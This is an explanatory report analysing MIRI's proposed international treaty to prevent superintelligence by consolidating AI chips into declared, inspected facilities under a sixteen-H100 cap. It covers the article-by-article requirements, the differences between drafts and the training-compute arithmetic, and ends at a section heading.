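# Consolidating and monitoring AI chips under MIRI's 2025 proposal to ban superintelligence

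## AI chips, training compute and the book's case for a limit on hardware

In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, proposed that governments ban the development of superintelligent AI and enforce the ban by controlling the computer chips that AI developers depend on. Nearly all of the world's advanced AI chips would sit in declared data centres, where inspectors would check how they were used, and nobody could keep more than a handful anywhere else. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, made the case for a ban in their September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book's website has an annotated draft treaty. In November 2025 MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a longer model agreement with its own commentary.

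### Chips, clusters and the units of compute

An AI chip is a processor designed mainly for training or running AI models. It performs huge numbers of multiplications and additions in parallel, which is most of the work a neural network requires. Many AI chips descend from graphics processing units (GPUs), and people in the field still call them that. Analysts usually measure other chips against Nvidia's H100, converting them into "H100-equivalents" to add up capacity across brands. The H100 sold for about $34,000 at its release in 2022, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. An AI chip now draws around 1,000 watts at full load, about as much as a microwave oven. By Epoch AI's count, the five biggest designers had delivered a total of about 20 million AI chips by late 2025.

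Training a leading model takes far more arithmetic than one chip can do in a reasonable time, so developers network thousands of chips into a cluster. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes Nvidia's standard rack, a cabinet a little over two metres tall that holds 72 chips and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre. Fast links within and between racks let the chips swap intermediate results and work on one job. The largest known site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of about 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to November 2026 figures in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*.

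These clusters do two kinds of work, training and inference. Training sets a model's parameters, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine how it behaves. The chips process data, score the model's output, adjust the numbers slightly and repeat. Further training after the first large run is called post-training. Inference is the use of the finished model, as when a chatbot answers a question. Peter Barnett of MIRI writes in *The Closing Window* (2026) that a frontier training run takes 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, while a cluster of only a few can run the resulting model. Inference still uses a lot of hardware in total because companies run so many copies at once. Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that about half of OpenAI's computing capacity in 2025 went to research and training and half to serving users. Since the same chips can often do either job,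 an inspector who has counted the chips in a building does not yet know whether anyone is training a new model there.

Two units that look alike measure different things. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication, and the size of a training run is a total number of FLOP. FLOP per second is a speed, and describes a chip or a cluster. They relate as distance does to speed:

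time = total FLOP ÷ FLOP per second

Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok 4. A 2024 iPad Pro, which performs about 3.8 × 10^13 operations per second, would take some 400,000 years to do the same computation. A cluster of 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips, probably the machine that trained OpenAI's GPT-4, performs about 7.5 × 10^18 operations per second and would take a little over two years. With 100,000 H100-equivalents, roughly what xAI used, the speed rises to about 10^20 operations per second and the time falls to two months. Real clusters run below their rated speed, so actual training takes longer. MIRI's rules limit the total operations used in training runs and also the number of chips anyone may hold outside a declared facility. The limit on chips, set at sixteen H100-equivalents in the November agreement, is in effect a limit on speed.

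### From superintelligence to hardware

Yudkowsky and Soares's central claim in the book is that humans will go extinct if anyone builds artificial superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) with methods and understanding anything like today's. Their MIRI colleagues Scher, Abecassis and others argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) that people need not fully accept this claim to support a halt, because even a 10% chance of extinction would justify one.

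Nobody knows how capable AI must be before it becomes dangerous, so Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that preventing superintelligence in practice means stopping all AI research and development. In *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, a page on the book's website, they attribute current progress to better chips, more chips used for longer, and better algorithms. The first two make up "compute", the field's word for computing power.

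The evidence that compute matters is strong. By Epoch AI's figures, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and developers have kept paying for more because it produces better models. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) reviews the "scaling laws" behind that spending, which describe how a language model's error at predicting the next word falls along a smooth curve as compute, data and model size rise. These curves are less reliable for predicting when a model will acquire a particular skill, which is one reason MIRI wants its limits set low.

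Better algorithms also reduce the number of operations needed to reach a given capability, though estimates of the yearly reduction vary widely. Scher and colleagues use a threefold reduction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six times, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* allows for ten times or more, and Barnett cites estimates as high as sixty. At any of these rates, a limit on hardware alone would become less effective over time, because a fixed number of chips could produce a more capable model every year. MIRI accepts this, so its plan also bans research that advances general AI capability.

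Some evidence suggests that algorithmic progress depends partly on hardware. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), most of the measured algorithmic gain between 2017 and 2023 may come from two changes that help more at larger scale. One is the move from an older network design to the transformer, which underlies today's language models, and the other is a better balance between model size and training data. If so, small clusters gain less from algorithmic progress than the averages imply, and a freeze on compute would also slow that progress, which would strengthen MIRI's case for starting with hardware. But the finding rests partly on extrapolation, and the period it covers ended before "reasoning" models came into use, which do much of their computation at inference.

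Yudkowsky and Soares start with chips because governments can find them. A data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips uses as much power as a small city and needs transmission lines and cooling equipment that satellites can see. Hiding the chips underground would not remove the need for power. By the rough calculation on the *If Anyone Builds It* site, 10,000 advanced chips running on diesel generators inside a mountain would need about one tank truck of fuel a day, and 200,000 would need twenty.

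Developing an algorithm leaves no comparable trail, so an observer would have to watch people. MIRI's publications differ on how many people have the necessary skill. The website suggests hundreds or low thousands, while the November agreement suggests thousands or tens of thousands.

The argument from visibility is convincing for giant sites but weak for clusters just above the sixteen-chip limit. Such a cluster fits in a fraction of one rack, where satellites won't detect it, so finding it takes sales records, informants and searches.

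A second reason for acting on chips is timing. Once a dangerous model exists, anyone who obtains its parameters can run it on a few chips. Barnett notes that the parameters of the top open models fit in a file of about one terabyte, and that a state could hardly prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy. Governments would then have to police inference on small clusters, which is far harder than policing a few very large training runs. MIRI therefore assumes in its scheme that governments will act before anyone trains a dangerous model, and Barnett counts as dangerous any model that can do a substantial part of AI research by itself. If someone has already trained such a model, the chip rules as drafted are too loose.

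### Four properties of compute

The fullest general argument for governing AI through its hardware predates the book. Sastry and colleagues, nineteen researchers from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, several universities and other institutions, argued that four properties make compute easier to govern than the other inputs to AI development.

First, compute is detectable. By their figures, a cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling and occupies an industrial building that needs permits and a grid connection. They caution that some data centres may be underground or inside other industrial plants, and that a satellite image of a data centre does not show whether its machines are working on AI.

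Compute is also excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, by unplugging it if necessary. While one user occupies a chip's capacity, nobody else can use it. Data and algorithms are different because a published method spreads easily. Sastry and colleagues note that the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s.

Quantifiability is the simplest of the four. Inspectors can count chips, and each chip model has a measurable speed, memory and connection bandwidth. There is no similar measure for a research team's talent.

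Finally, the supply chain for compute is concentrated. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates most advanced AI chips, and it relies on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. A regulator can therefore monitor new chips from the time they are made.

Sastry and colleagues graded the inputs to AI, and the finished model, on each property:

| | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Concentrated supply |
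|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

The grades are informed judgements rather than measurements, but the ranking is hard to dispute. It supports something narrower than MIRI's plan. Sastry and colleagues did not propose a ban, and they disagreed among themselves about which uses of compute governance were desirable. They warned about privacy, leaks of sensitive information and the concentration of power, and their first safeguard was to exclude small-scale AI computing from any controls. MIRI's limit of sixteen chips, about $500,000 worth of H100s in 2025, is well below the industrial scale they had in mind.

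### Where the idea came from

Sastry and colleagues credit Tim Hwang, writing in 2018, as among the first to draw attention to compute's role in AI governance. In 2020, *AI Chips*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argued that software, datasets and algorithms make poor targets for controls, which leaves hardware. The US government acted on similar reasoning in October 2022, when it restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. It aimed to hold back a rival and did not limit how many chips American companies could buy.

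In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a March 2023 essay for TIME magazine, Yudkowsky called on governments to shut down all large GPU clusters and all large training runs, with no exception for militaries. He also asked them to cap the compute anyone could use to train a model, lower that cap over the years as algorithms improved, and "track all GPUs sold". He wrote that states should fear a shooting conflict less than a breach of the moratorium. Much of the 2025 proposal already appears in one paragraph of the essay, but the essay did not explain how states that distrust one another would check compliance. Most of the later work addresses that problem.

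Some of the case for limiting hardware came from outside MIRI. In a November 2023 essay, the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposed hard caps on the compute used to train and to run AI. The revised version, *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre 2025), proposes enforcing the caps through law and through security features in the chips, relying on the small number of companies that make them. In February 2024, Sastry and colleagues listed possible measures, including an international registry of AI chips and ways to monitor workloads without exposing private data.

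MIRI concentrated on technical research into AI alignment, the problem of giving AI systems the goals their makers intend, until it began turning to policy in mid-2023. In May 2025, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) recommended that states build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt AI development on demand, whether or not they wanted to use it yet.

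Two months later Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, listed what such a halt would need and graded how ready each part was. They saw no technological obstacle to tracking chip shipments through manufacturers or to inspecting data centres. Moving chips into declared data centres would take significant effort. Chips that report their own location got the lowest grade, meaning that no working prototype existed. They called the grades preliminary. The grades cover only technology, so a measure that no government will accept can still score well.

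The same paper included a more drastic option, a worldwide stop to the production of new AI chips. The November agreement does not go that far. It allows chips to exist and companies to keep running current models, which Scher and colleagues present as a compromise between safety and political viability.

No government has adopted the scheme. Scher and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that the political will for it did not exist, and in August 2026 Barnett still described restraint as something governments might one day want. Because the plan has never been tried, it can only be judged on indirect evidence: the wording of the drafts and the arithmetic behind the cap, existing laws on compute and hardware, counts of chips and estimates of smuggling, engineering studies of tracking and monitoring, the current duties and finances of chipmakers and cloud companies, and the arguments of reviewers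 who have read the proposal closely.

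## What the book, the draft treaty and the November agreement require of chip owners

The book only suggests a limit on unmonitored chips. The online draft treaty includes that limit in a fifteen-article text. The November agreement revises the same articles and adds appendices, including a plan for finding and moving the chips. Scher and colleagues published the agreement in the July 2026 proceedings of the IASEAI conference on safe and ethical AI.

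Both drafts place duties on governments, which would have to pass national laws to bind the companies, universities and individuals that own chips. The drafts set out what governments would have to make owners do, but they don't show that governments could find the chips or that inspectors would catch anyone who cheated. Scher and colleagues do believe that their version "would be technically sufficient" if governments adopted it now, but that depends on engineering and intelligence work that no treaty text can settle. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the version on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, says its drafters are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law, and presents its numbers as best guesses that need more study.

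### From eight chips to sixteen

In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that international monitoring should begin above eight of the most advanced GPUs of 2024. *But you’re advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips*, another page on the website, explains why the number is so low. A limit that is too low would keep only a few people from working on interesting projects, since nine H100s would cost at least $270,000. But "erring too high means everyone dies," they write. They conclude that humanity should not try to find out exactly how large a data centre can get before it becomes risky.

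For a reader who accepts the premise about extinction, this is a strong argument for a low limit, but not for eight in particular. The same reasoning would support a limit of four chips or one, and the page's wording is "(say) eight". The argument also leaves out that a lower limit would give the authorities more small clusters to find and guard.

The online draft treaty raises the limit to 16 H100-equivalents. A footnote describes this as "twice the limit mentioned as a clearly-safe limit in the book" and as likely to remain safe for some time, but gives no reason for the doubling. It leaves later adjustments to the treaty's institutions. The November agreement keeps the limit at 16. Its commentary says the limit should be high enough that ordinary people do not cross it, and low enough that a prohibited training run on unmonitored chips would take impractically long.

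MIRI's *Summary* of the November agreement compares sixteen H100s to the cluster of a well-funded university lab, and estimates that one H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. It would therefore take roughly 50 to 160 home computers to reach the sixteen-H100 limit. Households are far below that, though a good machine-learning department may be close to or above it.

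Both drafts also changed what the limit applies to, from the book's number of unmonitored chips a person may own to the amount of computing capacity in one place or on one network. A company could still own a million chips, provided that every group above the limit was in a declared facility.

### What counts as a covered chip cluster

The drafts call a group of chips above the limit a "covered chip cluster", which the online draft defines as any set of AI chips, or any networked cluster, with a combined capacity of more than 16 H100-equivalents. One H100 performs 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers (989 trillion in the November agreement), so the limit is 15,840 trillion. Many chips run faster on shorter, less precise numbers, so the drafts also give the limit in a unit that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An 8-bit operation therefore counts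 half as much as a 16-bit one.

Chips count as one networked cluster if they are physically co-located, if the links between their separate servers add up to more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they are networked to work on a task together. MIRI chose 25 gigabits per second because internet connections outside data centres are slower, so chips do not form a cluster merely by being online. The third condition covers chips that work together over slower connections.

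Applied to some simple cases, the definition works like this:

| Chips | Covered? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| One server with eight H100s | No | 8 H100-equivalents |
| Two such servers in one room | No | Exactly 16, and the definition starts above 16 |
| Three such servers in one building | Yes | 24 H100-equivalents; one of the drafts' own examples |
| Three such servers in three cities, working on one task | Yes | They count together as a network |
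| Three such servers in three cities, each working alone | Probably not | Three separate sets of 8, unless someone split them up to avoid the rule |
| One Nvidia GB200 NVL72 | Yes | 72 chips in a single rack; also one of the drafts' examples |

The other examples in the drafts are a group of 32 Google TPU v6e chips, Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, and every supercomputer. The table includes "probably" because the phrase "any set of AI chips" is loose and could mean all the chips one owner holds anywhere in the world. But the examples and the rest of the treaty make sense only if what matters is where the chips are and whether they are connected.

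The definition applies regardless of who owns the chips. Suppose three small companies each rent space in the same commercial data centre for one eight-chip server. None owns more than eight chips, but the building contains 24, and the example of three servers in one building would seem to cover them. A university with one server in each of three departments could have a similar problem. The definition adds the bandwidth of links together, so three ordinary 10-gigabit connections between the servers could exceed the 25-gigabit threshold.

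The rules are less clear about home and office computers. The drafts define AI chips as circuits designed primarily for AI, but also include GPUs as a class and hardware that people could effectively repurpose for AI. At MIRI's ratio of three to ten per H100, an office with 200 PCs would hold between 20 and 67 H100-equivalents if their processors counted. MIRI clearly doesn't intend to cover that office, since its summary says the limit is designed to exclude most household and personal use. But both drafts leave the precise definition of an AI chip to an unwritten annex, which would determine whether the rules affect thousands of organisations or far more.

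The November agreement adds a test based on memory. It covers any cluster that exceeds either the speed of sixteen H100s or their combined memory of 1,280 gigabytes. The memory test is meant to make it harder to spread an illegal training run over many small groups of chips. If a chip had as much memory as an H100 but a quarter of its speed, an owner could keep 64 of them together without monitoring under the online draft, but only 16 under the November agreement.

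### Article V, clause by clause

Article V, "Chip Consolidation", sets out the rules for these clusters in seven paragraphs, which differ only slightly between the drafts. MIRI modelled the article's declarations and inspections partly on START I, the 1991 treaty on US and Soviet nuclear arsenals.

The main duty is in paragraph 1, which requires each government to ensure that every covered chip cluster in its jurisdiction is in a facility it has declared to the treaty body, and that the chips there are open to monitoring. (The online draft calls this body the International Superintelligence Agency, and the November agreement calls it the Coalition Technical Body.) Armed forces and intelligence agencies are not exempt. The definition covers every supercomputer, so a government would have to declare the ones it uses for weapons research, although both drafts allow different monitoring methods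 at sites that matter to national security.

The drafts also suggest that an inspection team should be able to reach any cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. Governments should "aim to avoid" keeping AI chips in the same facility as unrelated computers. Many cloud companies would find that awkward if their buildings hold both, though the wording leaves room for exceptions.

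The article's broadest power over owners is at the end of paragraph 1. Governments may not spread AI chips over so many places that monitoring them all becomes infeasible, and they must consolidate the chips into fewer facilities if the treaty body requests it. Neither draft sets a maximum number of sites, requires a notice period or gives owners a right of appeal, so a company could pay to secure a declared facility and have to leave it a year later.

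Paragraph 2 lets chips below the limit stay where they are without monitoring, provided that nobody combines or links them into a covered cluster, rotates them among sites to defeat monitoring, or uses them for prohibited training. Governments need only make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales and spot new clusters as people assemble them. This duty is much weaker than the one for large sites, and it applies to the chips that are hardest to find. Through a small slip, the paragraph describes exempt groups as having less than 16 H100-equivalents, while the definition covers groups with more than 16. A group with exactly 16, such as two full eight-chip servers, is therefore neither exempt nor covered.

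Paragraph 3 gives each government 120 days from the treaty taking effect to locate, inventory and consolidate all covered clusters. That conflicts with the timetable MIRI attached to the November agreement, in which the authorities find clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. They do not find all the clusters between 16 and 100 until the second year. The timetable expects owners to have reported every covered cluster by day 100, but a government that followed it would still be in breach of Article V on day 121. Negotiators could solve this with separate deadlines for different sizes, since 120 days is realistic, on MIRI's own estimates, only for the larger clusters.

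The same paragraph bars governments from splitting up or concealing clusters to get around the rule. An owner with 24 chips could not avoid the rule by sending eight of them to another building. But the ban starts when the treaty takes effect, and Article V does not cover owners who divide or sell their clusters in the months before.

While the chips are being moved, inspectors may visit sites, check documents and inventories, and accompany the national authorities (paragraph 4). They may also require chain-of-custody records, which show who held a chip at each stage. A separate article allows challenge inspections of suspected hidden sites at short notice. In the online draft, a majority of the governing council must approve each inspection, the host country must then grant access within 24 hours, and no country has to accept more than 20 a year unless the council changes the limit. Employees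 who report concealed chips get legal protection, and any confidentiality agreement that would stop them is void.

Under paragraph 5, each government must give the treaty body a register of its covered clusters, also within 120 days. The register lists where the chips are, their type and number, their serial numbers or other identifiers where these exist, and how they are connected. Inspectors need the connections to know which chips could work together on one training run, which they cannot work out from a count alone. Governments must update the register at least every 90 days.

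Paragraph 6 requires governments to give the treaty body at least 14 days' notice of any planned transfer of AI chips, at home or abroad. In emergencies they may move chips first and report as soon as they can. The rule is not limited to covered clusters. Read literally, it would prevent someone who lawfully keeps a single H100 without monitoring from selling it to a neighbour unless the government first notified the treaty body. The government would also have to give notice each time a data-centre operator planned a shipment of spare parts that included a chip. The rule may be meant only for large shipments, but it would need a minimum size to make that clear.

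Broken and surplus chips count as working ones until the treaty body certifies their destruction or coordinates its certification (paragraph 7). Nobody may destroy chips without supervision, or salvage and resell components without permission. Otherwise, an owner could report a thousand chips as scrapped and install them somewhere else. Owners would also have to store and account for hardware they now discard or sell for parts.

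### What would move and what would stay

Under consolidation, most AI chips would stay where they are, and their owners could keep them and continue using them for permitted work.

Data centres with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents would generally stay where they are, with equipment to monitor chip use and added security to stop anyone removing chips. They could keep serving customers during these changes. Clusters below 1,000 would move into larger shared facilities. The plan has no fixed rule for those in between, and where they go seems to depend on whether the existing building can be made secure enough.

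Owners whose clusters were moved would use their chips over a network. *Article V*, the website's commentary on the clause, argues that this is not overly onerous because cloud customers already work this way. That is fair for many owners. A university lab with 24 H100s, for example, would ship its three servers to a declared facility and log in from its own offices. The comparison is weaker for organisations that bought their own hardware to keep sensitive data on site, such as a hospital working with patient records. They would have to trust the host facility and its inspectors with their machines.

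Under MIRI's plan for the November agreement, governments could buy chips outright or offer cheap electricity to owners who move their chips into monitored facilities. They could also pay a reduced price for broken chips, so that officials could certify the destruction. MIRI suggests that the US government might take chips under its constitutional power to acquire private property for public use, which requires compensation. These measures appear in the commentary and appendices, but Article V itself does not promise owners any payment.

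### Why the plan depends on physical access

MIRI wants chips in known buildings because nobody can securely monitor today's chips from a distance. According to the *If Anyone Builds It* site, inspectors need physical access to check what existing chips are doing, for example to take measurements inside the data centre. Current chips have some security features, and a software update could make them report their location. But an owner could decline the update, and a capable government could probably defeat it. MIRI considers consolidation the only feasible option at present, short of destroying the world's AI chips.

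This is a good reason to make owners declare where their chips are. It is a less convincing reason to move small clusters, since an inspector could also visit 24 chips in a university basement. The reason to move them is that the treaty calls for continuous monitoring, and cameras and resident inspectors are practical in a few hundred large buildings but not in many thousands of server rooms. A government that wanted a milder version could register small clusters without moving them and inspect them occasionally, but they would be unwatched most of the time.

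MIRI accepts that consolidation might become unnecessary if manufacturers built new chips with better security and designed them for monitoring, because remote checks could then be sufficient. Older chips would remain a problem until they wore out or were destroyed. The treaty body could propose looser definitions as the technology improved, but neither draft has a clause that would automatically release owners once remote monitoring became reliable.

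MIRI's second reason for consolidating chips is that if a country broke the agreement and began a rush to superintelligence, its rivals could more easily watch and disable chips at a limited number of known sites. Knowing this might deter the country from trying. Both drafts allow governments to use military force against AI hardware as a last resort, so a declared data centre would be a potential target. MIRI considered requiring these sites to be away from population centres but decided against it, partly because it expects governments could usually shut one down without much collateral damage, and partly because many are already near cities.

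### How the two drafts differ

The online draft describes a broad international organisation, while the November agreement is closer to a pact between two rivals that other countries may join. Most of the differences that matter to chip owners follow from that change.

| | Online draft treaty | November agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Governing council | 15 members: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected | The United States and China at first |
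| Council decisions | Usually by majority | By consensus, with a veto for each member |
| Monitoring of declared facilities | By the treaty body | By the member governments, with the treaty body coordinating |
| Mid-sized training runs | Approved if the treaty body does not respond within 30 days | Need approval from US and Chinese inspectors |
| Moving chips | The treaty body must have a chance to observe | The treaty body must approve |
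| Test for a covered cluster | Speed | Speed or memory |
| Chip production | Monitored | Monitored, and the council may limit annual output |
| Disabling chips remotely | No provision | A possible method of enforcement |

The choice of council affects how stable the sixteen-chip limit would be. In both drafts, the head of the treaty body can change the limit immediately if waiting would be a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. Under the online draft, ten members make a quorum and a majority of those voting is enough, so as few as six countries could make a lower limit permanent. In the November version, the United States and China would both have to agree, which would give owners more protection against a sudden tightening that either government opposed. However, the limit could also stay too high if better algorithms made small clusters dangerous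 and either government blocked a reduction.

According to MIRI, the November agreement's council acts by unanimous consensus, and its functions include approving challenge inspections. If so, either government could block an inspection of a suspected site on its own territory. The other government would still have satellites and spies, and would no doubt take the refusal into account, but its inspectors could not enter the site.

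AI companies would notice the training rules most. Both drafts ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP (the November agreement's "Strict Threshold") and ban further training of existing models above 10^23. Runs below 10^22, the "Monitored Threshold", need no permission. For runs in between, the online draft would require developers to supply all the training code and an estimate of the FLOP required, and to give the treaty body's staff supervised access to the data. If the treaty body didn't respond within 30 days, the run could go ahead, but the body could extend this period as often as it liked by giving notice that it needed more time. A government could appeal if the delay became excessive.

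In the system MIRI describes for the November agreement, American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve each run, and silence does not count as approval. The treaty body can pause a run that alarms it, and developers may use only techniques on an approved list. An American company that wanted to train a modest medical model would need a Chinese official's consent, although the treaty body may authorise some specialised work, including runs for narrow medical purposes. The arrangement suits governments that do not trust each other, since neither has to rely on the other's word or on an international agency that its rival might influence. But it also lets each government hold up the other's lawful projects for commercial reasons, and companies on both sides would worry about who was reading their code.

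The November agreement also lets the council limit how many AI chips the world makes each year. The limit would allow owners to replace ageing chips and expand modestly, while preventing any country from stockpiling enough chips to move quickly after leaving the agreement. An owner with permission to operate a new data centre might therefore be unable to buy chips for it.

The power to disable chips remotely is more intrusive in principle, but it may be hard to use. The November agreement lists, among possible methods for checking chip use, a capability that would let the council switch chips off if it could not verify compliance. The council needs consensus, so a government suspected of cheating would apparently have to agree before anyone disabled its chips. MIRI's commentary mentions a tougher alternative, in which the United States and China each install a switch that can permanently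 shut down the other's clusters. MIRI left this out of the agreement, which it says uses only minimal methods of deterrence.

Under either draft, a company that had followed every rule would still lose its chips if its country withdrew. A country that wants to withdraw must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, either hand its covered clusters over to approved control outside its territory or make them permanently inoperable. Neither draft provides for compensating the owners.

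## Why sixteen chips: the arithmetic behind the cap

The sixteen-chip cap makes sense only alongside the training thresholds, because a run above the 10^24 FLOP limit would take years on sixteen unmonitored chips. It is hard to say whether 10^24 FLOP is a safe limit, since nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model needs, and the amount falls as algorithms improve.

### From chips to days

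Scher and colleagues do the sum for H100s working on 8-bit numbers, a format called FP8. The chip processes these at about 1,979 trillion operations per second, twice its 16-bit speed. They assume that it achieves half of that in practice, because chips spend part of any training run waiting for data. For sixteen chips:

16 × 1.979 × 10^15 × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP per second

At that speed the cluster reaches the Monitored Threshold of 10^22 FLOP in about 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days. The Strict Threshold of 10^24 is a hundred times larger, so it takes two years. With the book's eight chips the times double, to 14.6 days and four years. The same assumptions give these times for other clusters:

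| H100-equivalents | 10^22 FLOP (Monitored Threshold) | 10^23 FLOP (post-training limit) | 10^24 FLOP (Strict Threshold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 117 days | 3.2 years | 32 years |
| 8 | 14.6 days | 146 days | 4 years |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 73 days | 2 years |
| 100 | 28 hours | 12 days | 117 days |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 28 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours | 28 hours |
| 100,000 | 1.7 minutes | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours |

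Scher and colleagues call their assumptions "realistic but optimistic". A developer who kept using 16-bit numbers would need four years on sixteen chips. Shorter numbers make a run faster, but the November agreement still counts every 8-bit operation in full towards the training thresholds.

The table also shows why MIRI wants to cap chip holdings as well as training runs. From outside, a training run looks like any other heavy use of the same machines, so an inspector has to know where the chips are before checking what they do. An owner who hid a thousand H100s, a tiny part of the world's roughly 20 million AI chips, could finish a banned run in twelve days. With the cap in place, the authorities can act on an undeclared cluster without having to prove what its owner was computing.

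The cap protects the 10^24 threshold much better than the Monitored Threshold of 10^22. Sixteen chips running for a year perform about 5 × 10^23 operations, so someone within the cap could secretly complete a run fifty times the size of the Monitored Threshold. Scher and colleagues accept this, since they expect undeclared chips to be able to reach 10^22 but consider 10^24 "somewhat impractical". Reaching 10^24 with sixteen chips would take about two years, and such a run "would be unprecedentedly long and might be detected", according to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*.

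The arithmetic doesn't require a cap of exactly sixteen chips, since a banned training run would still take a year under a cap of 32. Part of the reason MIRI didn't set a lower cap is that small clusters are hard to find. It concedes that even clusters of sixteen probably can't be monitored reliably. Scher and colleagues say the treaty body might later have to lower the cap to eight.

### The reasons for 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24

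MIRI would prefer to limit what models can do, but developers only learn that after training, when it may be too late. The number of operations, which developers can estimate before training, is an imperfect substitute. With better data or algorithms, a smaller run can produce a more capable model than a larger one, and computation spent after the main training run has less predictable effects.

The Strict Threshold of 10^24 FLOP is slightly below the training compute of strong open models from 2025. DeepSeek-V3 used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b about 5 × 10^24. MIRI believed that neither these models nor the larger frontier models of the time were dangerous in the relevant sense, so a limit below them left some margin. It estimates that a training run at the threshold costs around a million dollars. Scaling laws can't be used to determine more exactly how much compute would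 be dangerous, partly because they apply only while algorithms and data stay the same. MIRI calls its choice a gamble that 10^24 FLOP is too little to train superintelligence with the methods and data available when the agreement starts. It compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake.

That is a fair argument for caution, but it would support 10^23 or 10^25 equally well. The choice of 10^24 rests on the observation that models of about that size had done no great harm by 2025.

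The Monitored Threshold of 10^22 is high enough that hobbyists will not cross it by accident, and models of that size have so far seemed harmless. The treaty body would use the monitored runs between the two thresholds to learn whether algorithms were still improving despite the research ban, and it could adjust the thresholds. Nobody checks runs below 10^22, so MIRI is also betting that secret research will not make them dangerous.

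The limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training applies to models that already exist when the agreement takes effect. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and they had published the parameters of many of them. Governments can't stop people from using the published models, but Scher and colleagues think governments can prevent large modifications to them.

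The hardware cap does less to enforce this rule. Sixteen chips reach 10^23 FLOP in 73 days, and a determined group could easily wait that long. Memory is the larger obstacle. The agreement allows an unmonitored cluster 1,280 gigabytes. The parameters of the biggest open models fill about a terabyte, and ordinary training needs several times that. Smaller models fit easily within the limit, as do methods that adjust only a small part of a large model.

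### What better algorithms do to the cap

All these times assume that the number of operations needed for a given capability stays the same. In the estimate Scher and colleagues use, that number falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 in 2024, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025).

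After three years the computation falls by 3 × 3 × 3, or 27-fold. What takes 10^24 FLOP today would then take about 3.7 × 10^22, and sixteen chips could do it in 27 days instead of two years. The result is very sensitive to the yearly rate:

| Yearly fall in computation needed | Days on 16 chips after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | 562 | 433 | 333 |
| 2-fold | 365 | 183 | 91 |
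| 3-fold | 244 | 81 | 27 |
| 10-fold | 73 | 7.3 | 0.7 |
| 20-fold | 37 | 1.8 | 0.1 |

In 27 days, sixteen chips could reproduce a model that MIRI considers safe today, though that does not mean they could produce superintelligence. The danger comes from what a longer run could then achieve. At the threefold rate, a two-year run started three years from now would be equivalent to 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP of training today, and one started in under six years would match the 5 × 10^26 FLOP that xAI used for Grok 4.

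The treaty body could respond by lowering the cap. To keep the two-year delay at a threefold annual rate, it would have to cut the cap from sixteen H100-equivalents to about five after one year, two after two years and 0.6 after three. At MIRI's ratio of three to ten home PCs per H100, the cap would fall to one home PC in roughly three and a half to four and a half years. Barnett thinks governance through compute would probably end at a similar point, when one consumer GPU is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

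Faster chips do not raise a cap on computing capacity, but they make it cheaper to reach. Epoch AI finds that AI chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023. If that continued, the $500,000 that sixteen H100s cost in 2025 would buy about three times as much capacity by 2028, and more groups could afford to reach the cap.

The research ban is meant to prevent both this erosion and sudden jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A similar discovery would shorten the two-year run to about 100 days, possibly without warning. An approach to AI that needed far less hardware could make the cap irrelevant. According to the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, a ban on new models would not remove the risk, because people could find more efficient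 methods by studying existing ones.

Without the research ban, the cap buys a few years at a threefold rate and one or two at a tenfold rate.

### Is threefold the right rate?

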